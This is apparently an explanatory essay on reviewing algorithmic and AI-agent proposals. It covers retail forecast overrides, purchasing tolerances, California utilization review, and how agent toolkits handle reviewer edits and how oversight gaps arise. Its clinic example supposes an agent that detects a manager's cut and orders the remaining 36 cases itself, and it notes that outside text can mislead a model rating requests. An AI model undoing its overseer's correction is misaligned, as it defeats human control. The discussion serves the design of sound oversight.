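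In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners made smaller changes as the forecasts improved. This is more encouraging than the Zurich experiment, perhaps because planners see the sales figures afterwards, while the Zurich participants got no feedback. But McKinley and colleagues also found that people reacted more strongly to errors from an AI system than to errors from a traditional model that performed equally well.

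### Staff who change orders and stock

A more accurate forecast does not always raise profit, because running out of a popular product may cost far more than having a few units left over. Some field experiments have therefore measured profits or sales directly.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products at the growth stage, but lowered it for mature and declining products. A tool that relies on past sales has little data on a new product, so a merchant's knowledge is more useful.

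FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a similar study of how a car-parts retailer chose which parts to stock in each shop. For one product category, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. The researchers judged that about four in five of these overrides (38% of all decisions) were probably mistakes. Managers also failed to step in on about 10% of decisions where they might have improved on the model.

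Here too, overrides were more useful for new products, as well as for products with volatile demand. They were less useful when somebody was pressuring the manager. Some of the shops had independent owners, who were careful with cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. When managers overrode the model for these shops, they reduced the stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for shops the company owned. They often removed a part that would probably have sold.

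The evidence on uncertainty is mixed. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found in another retail experiment that people helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty, and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. Volatile demand alone therefore does not justify an edit. A better test is whether the person knows something that the software does not use, such as a strike at a supplier, the example given in the study of AI forecasts.

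Supermarket managers have this kind of knowledge about their own shops. In *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007) studied 19,417 combinations of product and shop across five shops of one chain. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, taking into account the work of unpacking and shelving goods, which the ordering software ignored. The researchers concluded that the changes added value. They then wrote a rule that imitated the managers and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

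Once the software follows such a rule, managers no longer have to make the same edit every week. But a company has to know why managers make an edit before building it into the software. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers also delayed some recommended orders and rushed others, and attributed this to bias. In an ordering system's records, these changes would look much like the edits worth copying.

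The stage at which people make their edit may also matter. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a chain of car-parts shops change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out the stock. Profitability rose by 4.92% compared with full automation. In the 2020 experiment, where merchants overrode the tool's decisions, profitability had fallen by 5.77%.

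This is suggestive, but the two experiments were separate, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. One plausible reason for it is that a merchant may know that demand will rise but not how much stock that requires, which the algorithm can calculate. At the clinic, the manager would correct the monthly use of gloves to 4 cases and let the agent rework the order, the delivery and the check against the wholesaler's minimum.

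### Limits on edits

A company can restrict how many edits its staff make, to get the benefit of their knowledge without their mistakes. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. An AI system decided how much of each product to put in each machine. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three rules.

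| Rule | Effect on stock | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free changes | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

When workers could make changes freely, they cut stock that would have sold. Once they were limited to two reductions per machine, they chose more carefully which products to cut, and the company held less stock without losing sales. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products at the growth stage, as in the car-parts experiment.

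Unlike the limits on size in the laboratory experiments, a limit on the number of edits still lets a manager correct a large error such as the glove order. But some proposals have more than two serious errors, so the limit suits a system whose proposals are mostly sound.

Another approach is to predict which edits will do harm and block only those. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tried this at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets the discount on most products, and category managers can override it with a lower price. The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. Their changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

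For each change, the researchers compared the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price. Their first experiment covered 32,000 products whose proposed changes were predicted to do poorly, and blocking these changes raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked every change in the treatment group, regardless of its prediction. Revenue fell, but the effect on profits was not significant. In this experiment, the changes predicted to do well had raised profits. Blocking those predicted to do poorly again seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant.

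The results favour filtering edits over allowing all edits or none. But a filter can block a good edit if its predictions contain the same mistake as the proposal. At the clinic, if the manager cut the glove order from 40 cases to 4, a filter that also confused boxes with cases would predict a severe shortage and block the correction.

### Amending purchases and expense claims

In purchasing, an employee requests goods and a reviewer with authority over the budget decides whether to buy them. Purchasing systems commonly let the reviewer amend the request in several ways. The reviewer can approve items individually, so that a dispute about one does not delay the others. They can also reduce a quantity or an amount, or return the request with a comment for the employee to revise it.

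Expense claims work in much the same way, except that the employee has usually spent the money already. If a hotel cost £180 and the limit is £150, the reviewer can approve £150 and the employee bears the other £30. Rejecting the whole claim would leave the employee £180 out of pocket. The US Federal Travel Regulation, which covers civilian federal employees, requires an agency that disallows part of a claim to pay the undisputed part, explain the decision and tell the employee how to appeal.

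A reviewer can reduce an amount from the receipt alone, but has to send the claim back to the employee to find out who attended a dinner or which project it was for. Rules like these establish what reviewers may do with a claim, but don't show how often reviewers cut a valid claim or pay an invalid one. The retail experiments are better evidence on whether people's changes help.

Organisations also need a rule for orders that change after approval. A code project can cancel the approval whenever the code changes, but purchasing departments often allow a tolerance, and purchasing software from Oracle and SAP supports this. For example, the clinic might require re-approval only if a change raises the total by more than 10%, so the manager could raise the £2,500 order to £2,700 without re-approval, but not to £2,800.

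A tolerance rule can miss repeated small increases if the software compares each version of an order only with the one before. If someone raises a £2,500 order by 9% three times, each increase is within the tolerance, but the total reaches about £3,238, nearly 30% more than the reviewer approved. Comparing each version with the last approved one prevents this.

A tolerance for increases also misses harmful reductions, because it only guards against overspending. Cutting the disinfectant from 24 bottles to 2 saves £110 and triggers no check. The change to the gloves triggers none either, though it takes the order below the wholesaler's £1,000 minimum. An organisation that also worries about running out of supplies would need limits in both directions, and probably limits on individual lines.

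Re-approval also depends on how closely the second person looks. At Zalando, pricing managers approve the category managers' changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts fits each country's limits and do not consider individual prices, so only the category manager has judged each price. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) describes a different arrangement, in which a supervisor chooses between the AI system's forecast and the planner's revision. The supervisor can then reject a bad edit and keep the original, instead of sending everything back.

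### Padding

People who expect a cut may ask for more than they need. If a reviewer always trims requests by a fifth, a department that honestly asks for the £10,000 it needs gets only £8,000, while one that asks for £12,500 gets the full £10,000. A reviewer who notices the padding will cut deeper, and the department will then ask for still more, an escalation that the formal models also describe.

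Conditions at the companies in the forecasting study could have encouraged padding. Fildes and colleagues cite a survey in which 70.4% of US respondents preferred to forecast too low, and one of the companies they studied preferred to forecast too high. They also warn that if a company automatically corrects its planners' changes, the planners may distort their numbers in advance to cancel out the correction. The rule of halving every increase therefore calls for caution. It worked on past data from planners who did not know about it, but planners who knew could defeat it by doubling their increases.

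A reviewer can reduce padding by cutting requests for a stated reason, such as a stock count, instead of by a habitual percentage. The requester gains nothing by inflating the number if the reviewer actually checks.

### Treatment requests in California

California records a reduced medical request as a separate outcome from an approval or a denial. When a doctor wants to treat someone with a work injury, the organisation handling the claim checks the request against treatment guidelines, which is called utilization review. The organisation can approve, modify or deny each service separately, so a drug and a scan in the same request may get different decisions. A claims adjuster or nurse can approve a service, but only a physician may modify or deny it.

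David, Bullis and colleagues (2019) calculated the share of each outcome for January to October 2018 in *Post-Reform Medical Service Approval Rates in California Workers' Compensation*. They work for the California Workers' Compensation Institute, a research body whose members are insurers and self-insured employers.

| Outcome | Share of services |
|---|---|
| Approved as requested | 92.5% |
| Approved with modifications | 1.6% |
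| Denied | 5.9% |

The total includes much routine care that needed no formal review. Consultations and other visits made up 29% of services, and 99.7% of them were approved. About one in five of the services that did not go through as requested was modified. Under veto-only review, the patients whose services were modified would have received either more treatment than the guidelines support or none.

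Most modifications reduce a quantity. For example, the reviewer might approve ten sessions of physiotherapy instead of twenty. An injured worker can challenge a modification or denial by asking for an independent medical review, in which another physician reads the records but does not examine the worker. David and colleagues estimate that about 29% of modifications and denials went to such a review.

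Patients seem less likely to contest a reduction than a refusal. Modifications of quantity or duration made up one in five decisions, but at least 12% of the services that independent reviewers considered in 2018. The comparison is rough, because the 12% is a minimum and the figures come from different sets of records. If the difference is real, one reason may be that a patient with ten approved sessions can start treatment and may recover before needing more.

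Independent reviewers upheld 89.8% of the original decisions in 2025, according to *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes* (Young and Bullis, 2026), a later study from the same institute. The state's Department of Industrial Relations (DIR, 2026) reports the matching overturn rate of 10.2%, down from 12.7% in 2024.

These rates combine modifications with denials, and about one in eight of the 2025 cases was a modification. In physical therapy, modifications made up more than a fifth of the disputes, and reviewers upheld 90.4% of the decisions, close to the overall rate. This gives no sign that reviewers overturn modifications much more or less often than denials, but the evidence is weak because most of the physical therapy disputes were still denials.

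Young and Bullis take the high rate as a sign that the original decisions fit the guidelines. That is reasonable, but the rate does not show that the patients were better off. The independent physician generally applies the same guidelines, so if a guideline allows too few sessions for an unusual injury, both physicians may make the same mistake. Most modifications and denials also never reach independent review.

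One question in the 2019 study is whether patients should be able to appeal when the reviewer has changed only the quantity. There is a case for barring these appeals, since the median review took 30 days in 2025. But for a patient who needs twenty sessions, a limit of ten may matter as much as a refusal would to someone else. Barring these appeals would also give reviewers a reason to cut requests instead of refusing them, because nobody could challenge the cut.

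Years of modifications and denials also have not taught doctors to make requests that pass. The number of decision letters from independent review peaked at 184,735 in 2018, five years after the process began, although lawmakers had expected disputes to fall quickly as doctors learned which treatments met the standards. The number dropped to 127,215 in 2022, then rose to 152,350 in 2025. Part of the drop followed new guidelines on opioids and chronic pain and a list of drugs that doctors could prescribe without prior review, so clear rules in advance may have done more to reduce disputes than case-by-case corrections.

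A small group of doctors also made many of the disputed requests. In 2025, the top 1% of doctors who made such requests, 81 in all, accounted for 42% of them. Some may be padding their requests because they expect a cut, while others may treat unusually difficult patients or simply disagree with the guidelines. We can't tell from the counts which of these explanations applies.

Since January 2025, a separate California law, Senate Bill 1120, has regulated how health plans and health insurers use AI tools to review requests for care. It does not apply to workers' compensation. The law bars these tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that decision to a licensed physician or another qualified health professional. A tool may therefore flag a request for twenty sessions as unusually high, but a qualified professional has to decide whether to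 cut it to ten.

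## What agent software lets a reviewer change

The California law on health plans specifies who may cut a request for care. With an AI agent, what a reviewer may change depends mostly on the software, and often on a setting the developer chose.

### Products that offer approval, editing or feedback

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, has two forms of review. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates them with an agent that books employees' leave. With user confirmation, the employee sees the dates the agent wants to request and clicks "Confirm" or "Reject". With return of control, the agent passes the request to the developer's application instead of carrying it out. The application can show the request as a form, so an employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date. Return of control takes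 more work because the developer has to build the form and the code that submits the request.

Other toolkits let a reviewer only approve or reject a tool call. According to *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a run pauses until a person does one or the other. Agno's *User Confirmation* describes the same two options. *Per-tool approval mode*, a design proposal for agents in the website software Drupal, considers letting people edit a tool call's arguments but recommends leaving this out of the first version to keep it small. Developers may therefore omit editing to save work, rather than because they think a veto is safer.

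Where editing exists, it is often optional. Dataiku's *Human approval* describes a setting that lets users edit a tool call's inputs as well as confirm the call. LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lets the developer choose for each tool whether the reviewer may approve, edit, reject with feedback or "respond". "Respond" is meant for tools that ask the user a question. If a reviewer used it to refuse an order, the agent would treat the refusal as a successful result.

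Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes similar options in the company's toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK. The reviewer can approve a tool call, change it before it runs, or block it and suggest something else. The developer has to build the screen for this, and the guide's sample code lets the reviewer answer only yes or no.

Apache Airflow, a program that runs scheduled data tasks, can hold an AI model's output for review before later tasks use it. Airflow's *Single prompts* describes a review step where the reviewer can approve or reject the output, but can edit it only if the developer turns editing on. If nobody responds within a time limit set by the developer, the task fails by default. The developer can choose automatic approval instead, which at the clinic would send out an order that nobody had looked at.

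Airflow also has a review loop, described in Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*. The reviewer can approve the output, reject it or ask in writing for changes, but can't edit it directly. By default, the reviewer sees at most five versions and has to approve or reject the fifth. In recent releases, the reviewer can also respond from a general page of pending actions. That page has the same three options but doesn't show the output, so someone could approve it without reading it.

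### Plans in coding agents

Coding agents often let the user review a plan before any work starts. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent can read files and explore the project, but the software blocks changes until the user approves the plan. According to the software company OpenReplay, the user can press a key to open the plan in a text editor and delete steps or add notes, and the agent uses the edited plan when it writes code. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar read-only mode that produces a plan for the user to review and approve.

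Many people see these screens only if they switch to a mode that lets them check each action or review a plan first. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user.

| Software | Under review | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent toolkit | Tool call | Approve or reject |
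| Agno, user confirmation | Tool call | Approve or reject |
| Amazon Bedrock, user confirmation | Tool call | Approve or reject |
| Amazon Bedrock, return of control | Tool call | Whatever the developer's application allows, including edits |
| Dataiku | Tool call | Confirm, or edit if the developer allows it |
| LangChain | Tool call | Approve, edit or reject with feedback, as the developer allows |
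| Claude Agent SDK | Tool call | Approve, edit or reject with feedback, if the application offers these |
| Airflow, approval gate | Model's output | Approve or reject, or edit if the developer allows it |
| Airflow, review loop | Agent's output | Approve, reject or request changes in writing |
| Claude Code, plan mode | Plan | Edit the text, approve it or ask for changes |

### The path of an edit

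Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent runs on LangChain. The AI model makes a tool call to order 40 cases of gloves. The software checks the call against the developer's policy, which requires review for orders, so it saves the agent's state and pauses. The manager can answer minutes or days later.

The manager changes 40 to 4, and the application sends back a replacement for the whole call. In LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the replacement has one field for the tool's name and another for its full set of arguments.

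In a newer mode that handles each call separately, LangChain then checks the edit against the tool's schema, which describes the arguments the tool accepts. If the manager left a required field blank, the software reports which one and waits for a corrected answer. Otherwise, the order for 4 cases goes to the wholesaler. The model receives the result, by default with a note that a human reviewer replaced the call, and continues its work.

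In the Claude Agent SDK, by contrast, the model sees the result after an edit but "isn't told you changed anything", according to Anthropic. The model may not need to know about the company's sample edit, which redirects commands to a protected folder, but the omission matters more when the manager has cut an order by 90%.

With return of control on Bedrock, the application carries out the action itself and sends the result back to the agent. In the example in AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, the returned data includes the action's name and a text result, but has no field for changed arguments. Bedrock also ignores any user message sent in the same request, so the agent will learn about a reviewer's edit only if the application includes it in the result text.

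A reviewer's edit can also fail to reach the tool. According to Anthropic, the current Claude Agent SDK runs an approved tool call as the model wrote it unless the application returns a modified version. If the clinic's application showed an edit form but a bug dropped the manager's number, the wholesaler would get the model's original order for 40 cases. Older versions would have blocked the call if the application returned no arguments, which was less convenient but safer in this case.

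### Later steps that use the old quantity

Suppose the manager changes the agent's order from 40 cases of gloves to 4, and the wholesaler's system replies only "order accepted". If nobody tells the agent about the edit, its record contains its own request for 40 cases and a confirmation. It may book a pallet lorry for 40 cases and add 400 boxes to the stock records when only 40 boxes are coming. The next month, the records would show plenty of gloves, so the agent would order none.

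Telling the agent about an edit helps only with steps it has not yet taken. An AI model can issue several tool calls at once, such as the order and the delivery booking. In LangChain's per-call mode, calls that need no approval run immediately while the others wait. If only the order needs approval, the agent books the delivery while the manager is still reviewing the order. The older mode holds all the calls until the manager answers. It is still the default, but LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

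The developer can require approval for both calls, but the manager must then decide on each one separately. The manager could change the gloves and forget to change the lorry, the same kind of mistake hospital doctors made when adjusting order templates.

### Changes that the agent repeats or undoes

An agent that does detect the edit may try to correct it. LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because after a big change the model may re-evaluate its approach and "potentially execute the tool multiple times or take unexpected ...". The clinic's agent still assumes the clinic needs 40 cases, so when it detects that only 4 are coming, it could order the other 36 for £1,800.

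The manager would catch this if the second order came up for review. But the Claude Agent SDK and some other software also let users approve a call and skip the prompt for matching calls in future. If the manager had done that for glove orders, the order for 36 cases could go through without review. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each permission of this kind to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource. For example, the clinic could automatically approve glove orders of up to 5 cases and review larger ones.

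Sometimes the software causes the repeat. If the manager answers several of LangChain's per-call requests together and one answer is invalid, the other tools may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. For example, if the edit to the glove order is valid but the edit to the delivery has a blank date, the glove order may go through while its request stays on the list. Answering that request again would buy the gloves twice. LangChain advises checking the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

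LangChain also documents a case where the software ignores the reviewer's answer. A developer can write a condition for when to pause, and the software checks it again after the reviewer answers. Suppose the software pauses when an order exceeds the clinic's remaining budget, and a new month's budget arrives while the manager is deciding. The order no longer exceeds the budget, so the software discards the manager's answer and runs the tool, even if the answer was a rejection. The condition has to give the same result both times, so it is safest to base it only on what is in the tool call.

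A retry can also bring back the original proposal. At Apache Airflow's approval gate, the task fails if an edit doesn't fit the expected format, and retrying it runs the model again. The model might then propose another order for 40 cases to the manager.

If the developer turns on a feature that records an agent's steps, Airflow's review loop stores each written comment with a fingerprint of the output the reviewer was reading. After a failure such as a lost connection to the model, the software reapplies the comment only if the output is the same. Otherwise, it asks the reviewer again and drops any feedback from later rounds, according to Apache Airflow. This prevents an instruction about one order from changing another.

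### Checks that ran only on the original

AWS's leave example shows the third failure most clearly. An employee with 5 days of leave remaining asks for 3. The agent checks the balance and returns control to the application, and the employee then changes the 3 to 100. The agent does not check the new number, and AWS points out that the system behind the application has to catch it.

At the clinic, the manager might click at the start of the quantity field and type 4 without deleting the 40. The order would then be for 440 cases and total £22,500. A schema check would pass it, because 440 is a whole number. If the agent checked only its original £2,500 order against the budget, the new total would go unchecked.

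Anthropic lists six steps for a tool call in the Claude Agent SDK, in this order: the developer's own scripts, rules that deny calls, rules that require asking the reviewer, the permission mode, rules that allow calls, and the reviewer's decision. An edit at the last step therefore comes after the rules have run. A developer who has blocked a supplier should test whether the block still works when the reviewer types in that supplier's name.

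Apache Airflow used to lack some checks on reviewers' edits. According to its *Changelog*, the approval gate passed an edit on as plain text even when later tasks expected structured data. Since version 1.0.0 of its AI package, released on 19 October 2026, Airflow converts the edit back to the expected type and fails the task if it can't. *Package apache-airflow-providers-common-ai* lists a March 2026 fix that made the software enforce the setting for whether reviewers may edit. Hiding the edit field would not be enough if someone could still submit a changed version another way.

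The best remedy is to check the final version just before it takes effect. If the clinic's ordering system enforces the budget, the approved supplier list and the wholesaler's £1,000 minimum, those limits apply whether the agent or the manager entered the number. Fixed rules work better here than another AI model's judgment. AWS recommends them for deciding which actions need approval, because outside text could mislead a model into rating a dangerous request as safe.

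When an edit fails a check, LangChain's per-call mode reports the faulty field and lets the reviewer try again, keeping the rest of the edit. Airflow fails the whole task, which stops the bad edit but also discards the good ones.

### How NASA kept an edited plan consistent

Checking a final order does not help the manager see what else an edit should change. NASA dealt with this problem in MAPGEN, software that staff on Earth used to plan each day's work for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. Its automated planner proposed a schedule of photographs, measurements and drives. Staff could let it plan everything, have it schedule only certain activities, or move activities themselves.

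MAPGEN stored constraints between activities, such as one having to finish before another could start, or two being unable to run at the same time. When a planner dragged an activity to a new time, the software moved related activities to keep the constraints satisfied, while trying to change the rest of the plan as little as possible. Planners did not have to find every linked change by hand.

A similar tool at the clinic would link the choice of lorry to the number of cases. When the manager cut the gloves to 4 cases, it could replace the lorry with a van and warn that the £700 order was below the wholesaler's minimum. It should probably show the delivery change to the manager, who may have reasons for wanting the lorry.

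MAPGEN could maintain only the constraints in its model, and its planners scheduled days full of activities with clear rules about time and equipment. Current coding agents usually write plans as ordinary text, so if the user deletes a step, the file has no formal record of which other steps relied on it. The agent may work this out when it rereads the plan, but that depends on its judgment. A developer could ask the agent to list what each step depends on, though the list might be incomplete.

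MAPGEN's users also wanted explanations, because they often could not tell which constraint kept an activity from fitting or from moving past a certain point. If purchasing software does not accept 4 cases, it should likewise show that the wholesaler's minimum is the reason, so the manager can add masks instead of more gloves.

### Telling the agent what changed and why

By default, LangChain gives the model a note saying that a person replaced its call. The developer can reword the note or turn it off, but the wording is a general setting, so it won't include the manager's reason for a particular edit. Without that reason, the agent may still conclude that it should order another 36 cases.

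A more useful message would be: "The manager ordered 4 cases instead of 40. Each case holds 10 boxes, so this is enough for the month. Do not order more gloves, and book a van." It includes the new value, the fact the agent got wrong and the consequence for later steps. On Bedrock, the application can put this message in the result it returns. The manager would only have to type the reason, because the software can work out what changed by comparing the two versions.

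The manager can also reject the call and send the same explanation as an instruction. With the Claude Agent SDK, the model receives the message and may adjust its approach. If the agent then proposes 4 cases, its record matches the order, so it has no mismatch to correct later. The manager has to review the new proposal, so a direct edit with a reason is quicker for small corrections. A larger change is probably better as an instruction, given LangChain's warning about big edits.

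GitLab's design proposal *Flow Group Approval Steps and Work Items* would let any reviewer restart an automated process with all the reviewers' comments as context. The agent would get plenty of explanation, but the process would restart from the first step, so it could change parts the reviewers had already accepted. The proposal mentions restarting from a later step as a possible improvement.

### The Singapore Consensus and Article 14

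The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a July report by more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, says that major agent platforms have moved "beyond binary approve-or-reject gates". Its three examples are Bedrock's return of control, LangChain's edit option, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before some actions, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines certain high-risk tasks. None of these Operator controls is an edit, so the Consensus is describing a wider range of controls than editing.

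It argues that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, and that trying to do so leads to approval fatigue. It describes tools that operators can combine to suit the task's length and stakes. These include reviewing plans in advance, modifying proposed actions, having the agent flag uncertainty or irreversible steps, and redirecting it midway. It also reports Google Cloud's proposal to group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. The clinic could then cancel the glove order and the lorry together. This is a survey of what companies are building or proposing, so it is weak evidence about which tools catch the most errors.

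Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a legal requirement, but only for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
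- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar means.

A hiring system could probably comply without an edit field if a recruiter could discard its ranking of candidates and enter a different decision elsewhere. The recruiter would still need to understand the ranking well enough to know when to discard it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that orders gloves and printer paper would probably not count as high-risk.

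## Measuring oversight when reviewers edit

Agent software can log every approval, rejection and edit, but the log does not show whether the reviewer's decisions were right. With veto-only review, an organisation can compare the rejection rate with the share of proposals that turn out to be flawed. If 30% are flawed and reviewers reject 2%, they are missing most of the flawed proposals. Edits complicate this comparison, because counting an edited proposal as an approval hides the fault the reviewer found, while counting it as a rejection hides that the task went ahead.

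Reporting edits separately helps, but a high edit rate may mean that the agent writes poor proposals, that reviewers are careful, or that reviewers change things that were already fine. To distinguish these causes, an organisation needs to know whether each proposal was sound before the review and whether it was sound afterwards.

### The before-and-after table

In an invented example, an agent writes 100 plans, of which 30 are flawed. With veto-only review, the reviewers reject 20 of the flawed plans and 5 of the sound ones. The other 10 flawed plans run, and 25 tasks stay undone.

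Now suppose the reviewers can edit plans instead of rejecting them. They change 20 flawed plans and repair 16 of them. They also change 15 sound plans and break 3.

| Before review | What the reviewer did | After review | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Left it alone | Flawed | 10 |
| Flawed | Edited it | Sound | 16 |
| Flawed | Edited it | Flawed | 4 |
| Sound | Left it alone | Sound | 55 |
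| Sound | Edited it | Sound | 12 |
| Sound | Edited it | Flawed | 3 |

In total, 17 flawed plans run, compared with 10 under the veto, but no task stays undone. Which is better depends on the costs. If a flawed run costs F and an undone task costs U, editing is better when

17F < 10F + 25U, which means F < 25U/7, or about 3.6U.

If an undone task means an hour of work for someone at the clinic, editing is better as long as a flawed run creates less than about 3.6 hours of work. For a task like deleting patient records, a flawed run could easily create more than that, and the veto would be better.

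Reviewers do best when they can both edit and reject plans. If they had recognised the 4 plans they could not repair and rejected them, 13 flawed plans would have run and 4 tasks would have stayed undone. That is better than the result with only a veto, as long as a flawed run does less harm than 7 undone tasks.

Three measures can be calculated directly from the table. The edit rate is 35%. Reviewers removed 16 of the 30 errors (53%) and broke 3 of the 70 sound proposals (about 4%).

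The edit rate alone provides little information about the other two measures. Another team might also edit 35 plans, 10 of them flawed and 25 sound. If it repaired 5 of the flawed plans and broke 5 of the sound ones, it would finish with 30 flawed plans, as many as it started with.

Reviewers who break only a small share of sound proposals can also do a lot of harm when the agent is good. If only 5 of 100 plans were flawed and the original reviewers kept their rates, they would repair about 2.7 plans and break about 4.1, so there would be more flawed plans after review than before. At these rates, editing reduces the number of flawed plans only if more than about 7.4% are flawed before review. An organisation that upgrades its agent should therefore measure its reviewers again.

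The table also treats all flaws as equal. A reviewer who fixes sixteen wrong budget codes but triples three orders scores well by these counts, even though the edits lose the clinic money. When flaws differ a lot in cost, it is better to add up the costs than to count the plans.

### What a high edit rate can mean

Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, collected data of this kind for machine translation. They asked 33 translation students to correct Finnish translations that three systems had produced from an English text, making only essential changes. The researchers then judged whether each edit was correct and whether it was necessary. They used the definitions from Koponen and Salmi's pilot study, in which a correct edit has the right meaning and grammar, and a necessary one fixes a problem with meaning, grammar or comprehensibility.

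| | Neural system | Rule-based system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total edits | 1,667 | 1,972 | 1,499 |
| Fixed an error | 992 (60%) | 667 (34%) | 1,009 (67%) |
| Changed one acceptable version to another | 576 (35%) | 1,200 (61%) | 393 (26%) |
| Tried to fix an error and failed | 52 (3%) | 41 (2%) | 60 (4%) |
| Introduced an error | 47 (3%) | 64 (3%) | 37 (2%) |
| Errors remaining in unedited words | 49 | 80 | 56 |

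The students edited the rule-based translation the most, although it had the fewest errors to fix. It used the plural form of "you" and kept pronouns that Finnish speakers can leave out, and the students repeatedly changed both. Ranking the three systems by edit rate would have put the rule-based one last.

The edit rate also depends on the interface. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct machine translations of the same English texts into Italian or Dutch. Some translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while the Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. Each condition had three translators per language, so the exact figures are uncertain, but highlights seem to have raised the edit rate in Italian and lowered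 it in Dutch.

Even experts may revise their judgments at similar rates whether an AI's output is sound or flawed. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts gave their own ratings, saw the system's, and could then revise theirs. They revised 17% of their ratings when the system was right and 21% when the researchers had planted an error in its output. Because the experts were revising their own work, not the AI's, the result applies only loosely to editing AI proposals.

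### Edit distance and HTER

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, turned edit distance into a widely used score for machine translation. Their translation edit rate, or TER, is

TER = number of edits / average number of words in the human translations.

The edits are the fewest needed to turn the machine's sentence into a human translation of the same text. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase of any length. In one example, the machine wrote "this week the Saudis denied" where the human translator had "Saudi Arabia denied this week", and it left out the word "American". Matching the 13-word human translation takes one move, two replacements and one insertion, so the TER is 4/13, or 31%, which is harsh for a sentence with one word missing.

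Human-targeted TER, or HTER, avoids this problem. A person edits the machine's sentence just enough to make it fluent and accurate, and the score counts only those edits. In a test on 100 Arabic sentences, the average score fell from 49.6% to 33.5%, so about a third of the apparent errors were only differences in wording.

HTER still counts every edit equally. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentence about a man in a cage who enjoys rubbing the rusted bars. The Chinese translation rendered "bars" as "pub". Correcting it took little editing (an HTER of 0.33), but professional translators had rated its quality only 33 out of 100. Another translation, which was accurate but clumsy, was rated 73 even though an editor rewrote it completely (an HTER of 1.00).

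Across ten language pairs, the correlation between HTER and judged quality for individual sentences ranged from −0.14 to −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect match. The two measures agreed better when averaged over each language pair. Edit distance is therefore more useful for comparing large batches of proposals than for finding individual proposals that are badly wrong.

Changing one digit in an agent's proposal can matter more than rewriting a page of its text. Reducing a clinic's order from 40 cases of gloves to 4 deletes one character and saves £1,800, while rewriting the agent's explanation of the order might change two thousand characters without affecting what the wholesaler delivers. For orders, it makes more sense to measure the change in money, quantity or delivery date than the number of characters edited, though a cut that saves little money can still leave the clinic short.

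Edit distance also depends on who is editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), language technology specialists and translation professionals corrected the same machine translations. The technology specialists' average HTER score was more than ten points higher, perhaps because they were less familiar with guidelines that tell editors to make only necessary changes.

The flaws of edit distance as a measure of review matter most when pay depends on it. do Carmo and Kanojia (2024), in *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks*, point out that edit distance affects translators' rates of pay even though it captures their work imperfectly. A translator who earns more for a larger edit distance has a reason to make needless changes and is paid little for carefully confirming that a sentence is right.

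### Time per edit

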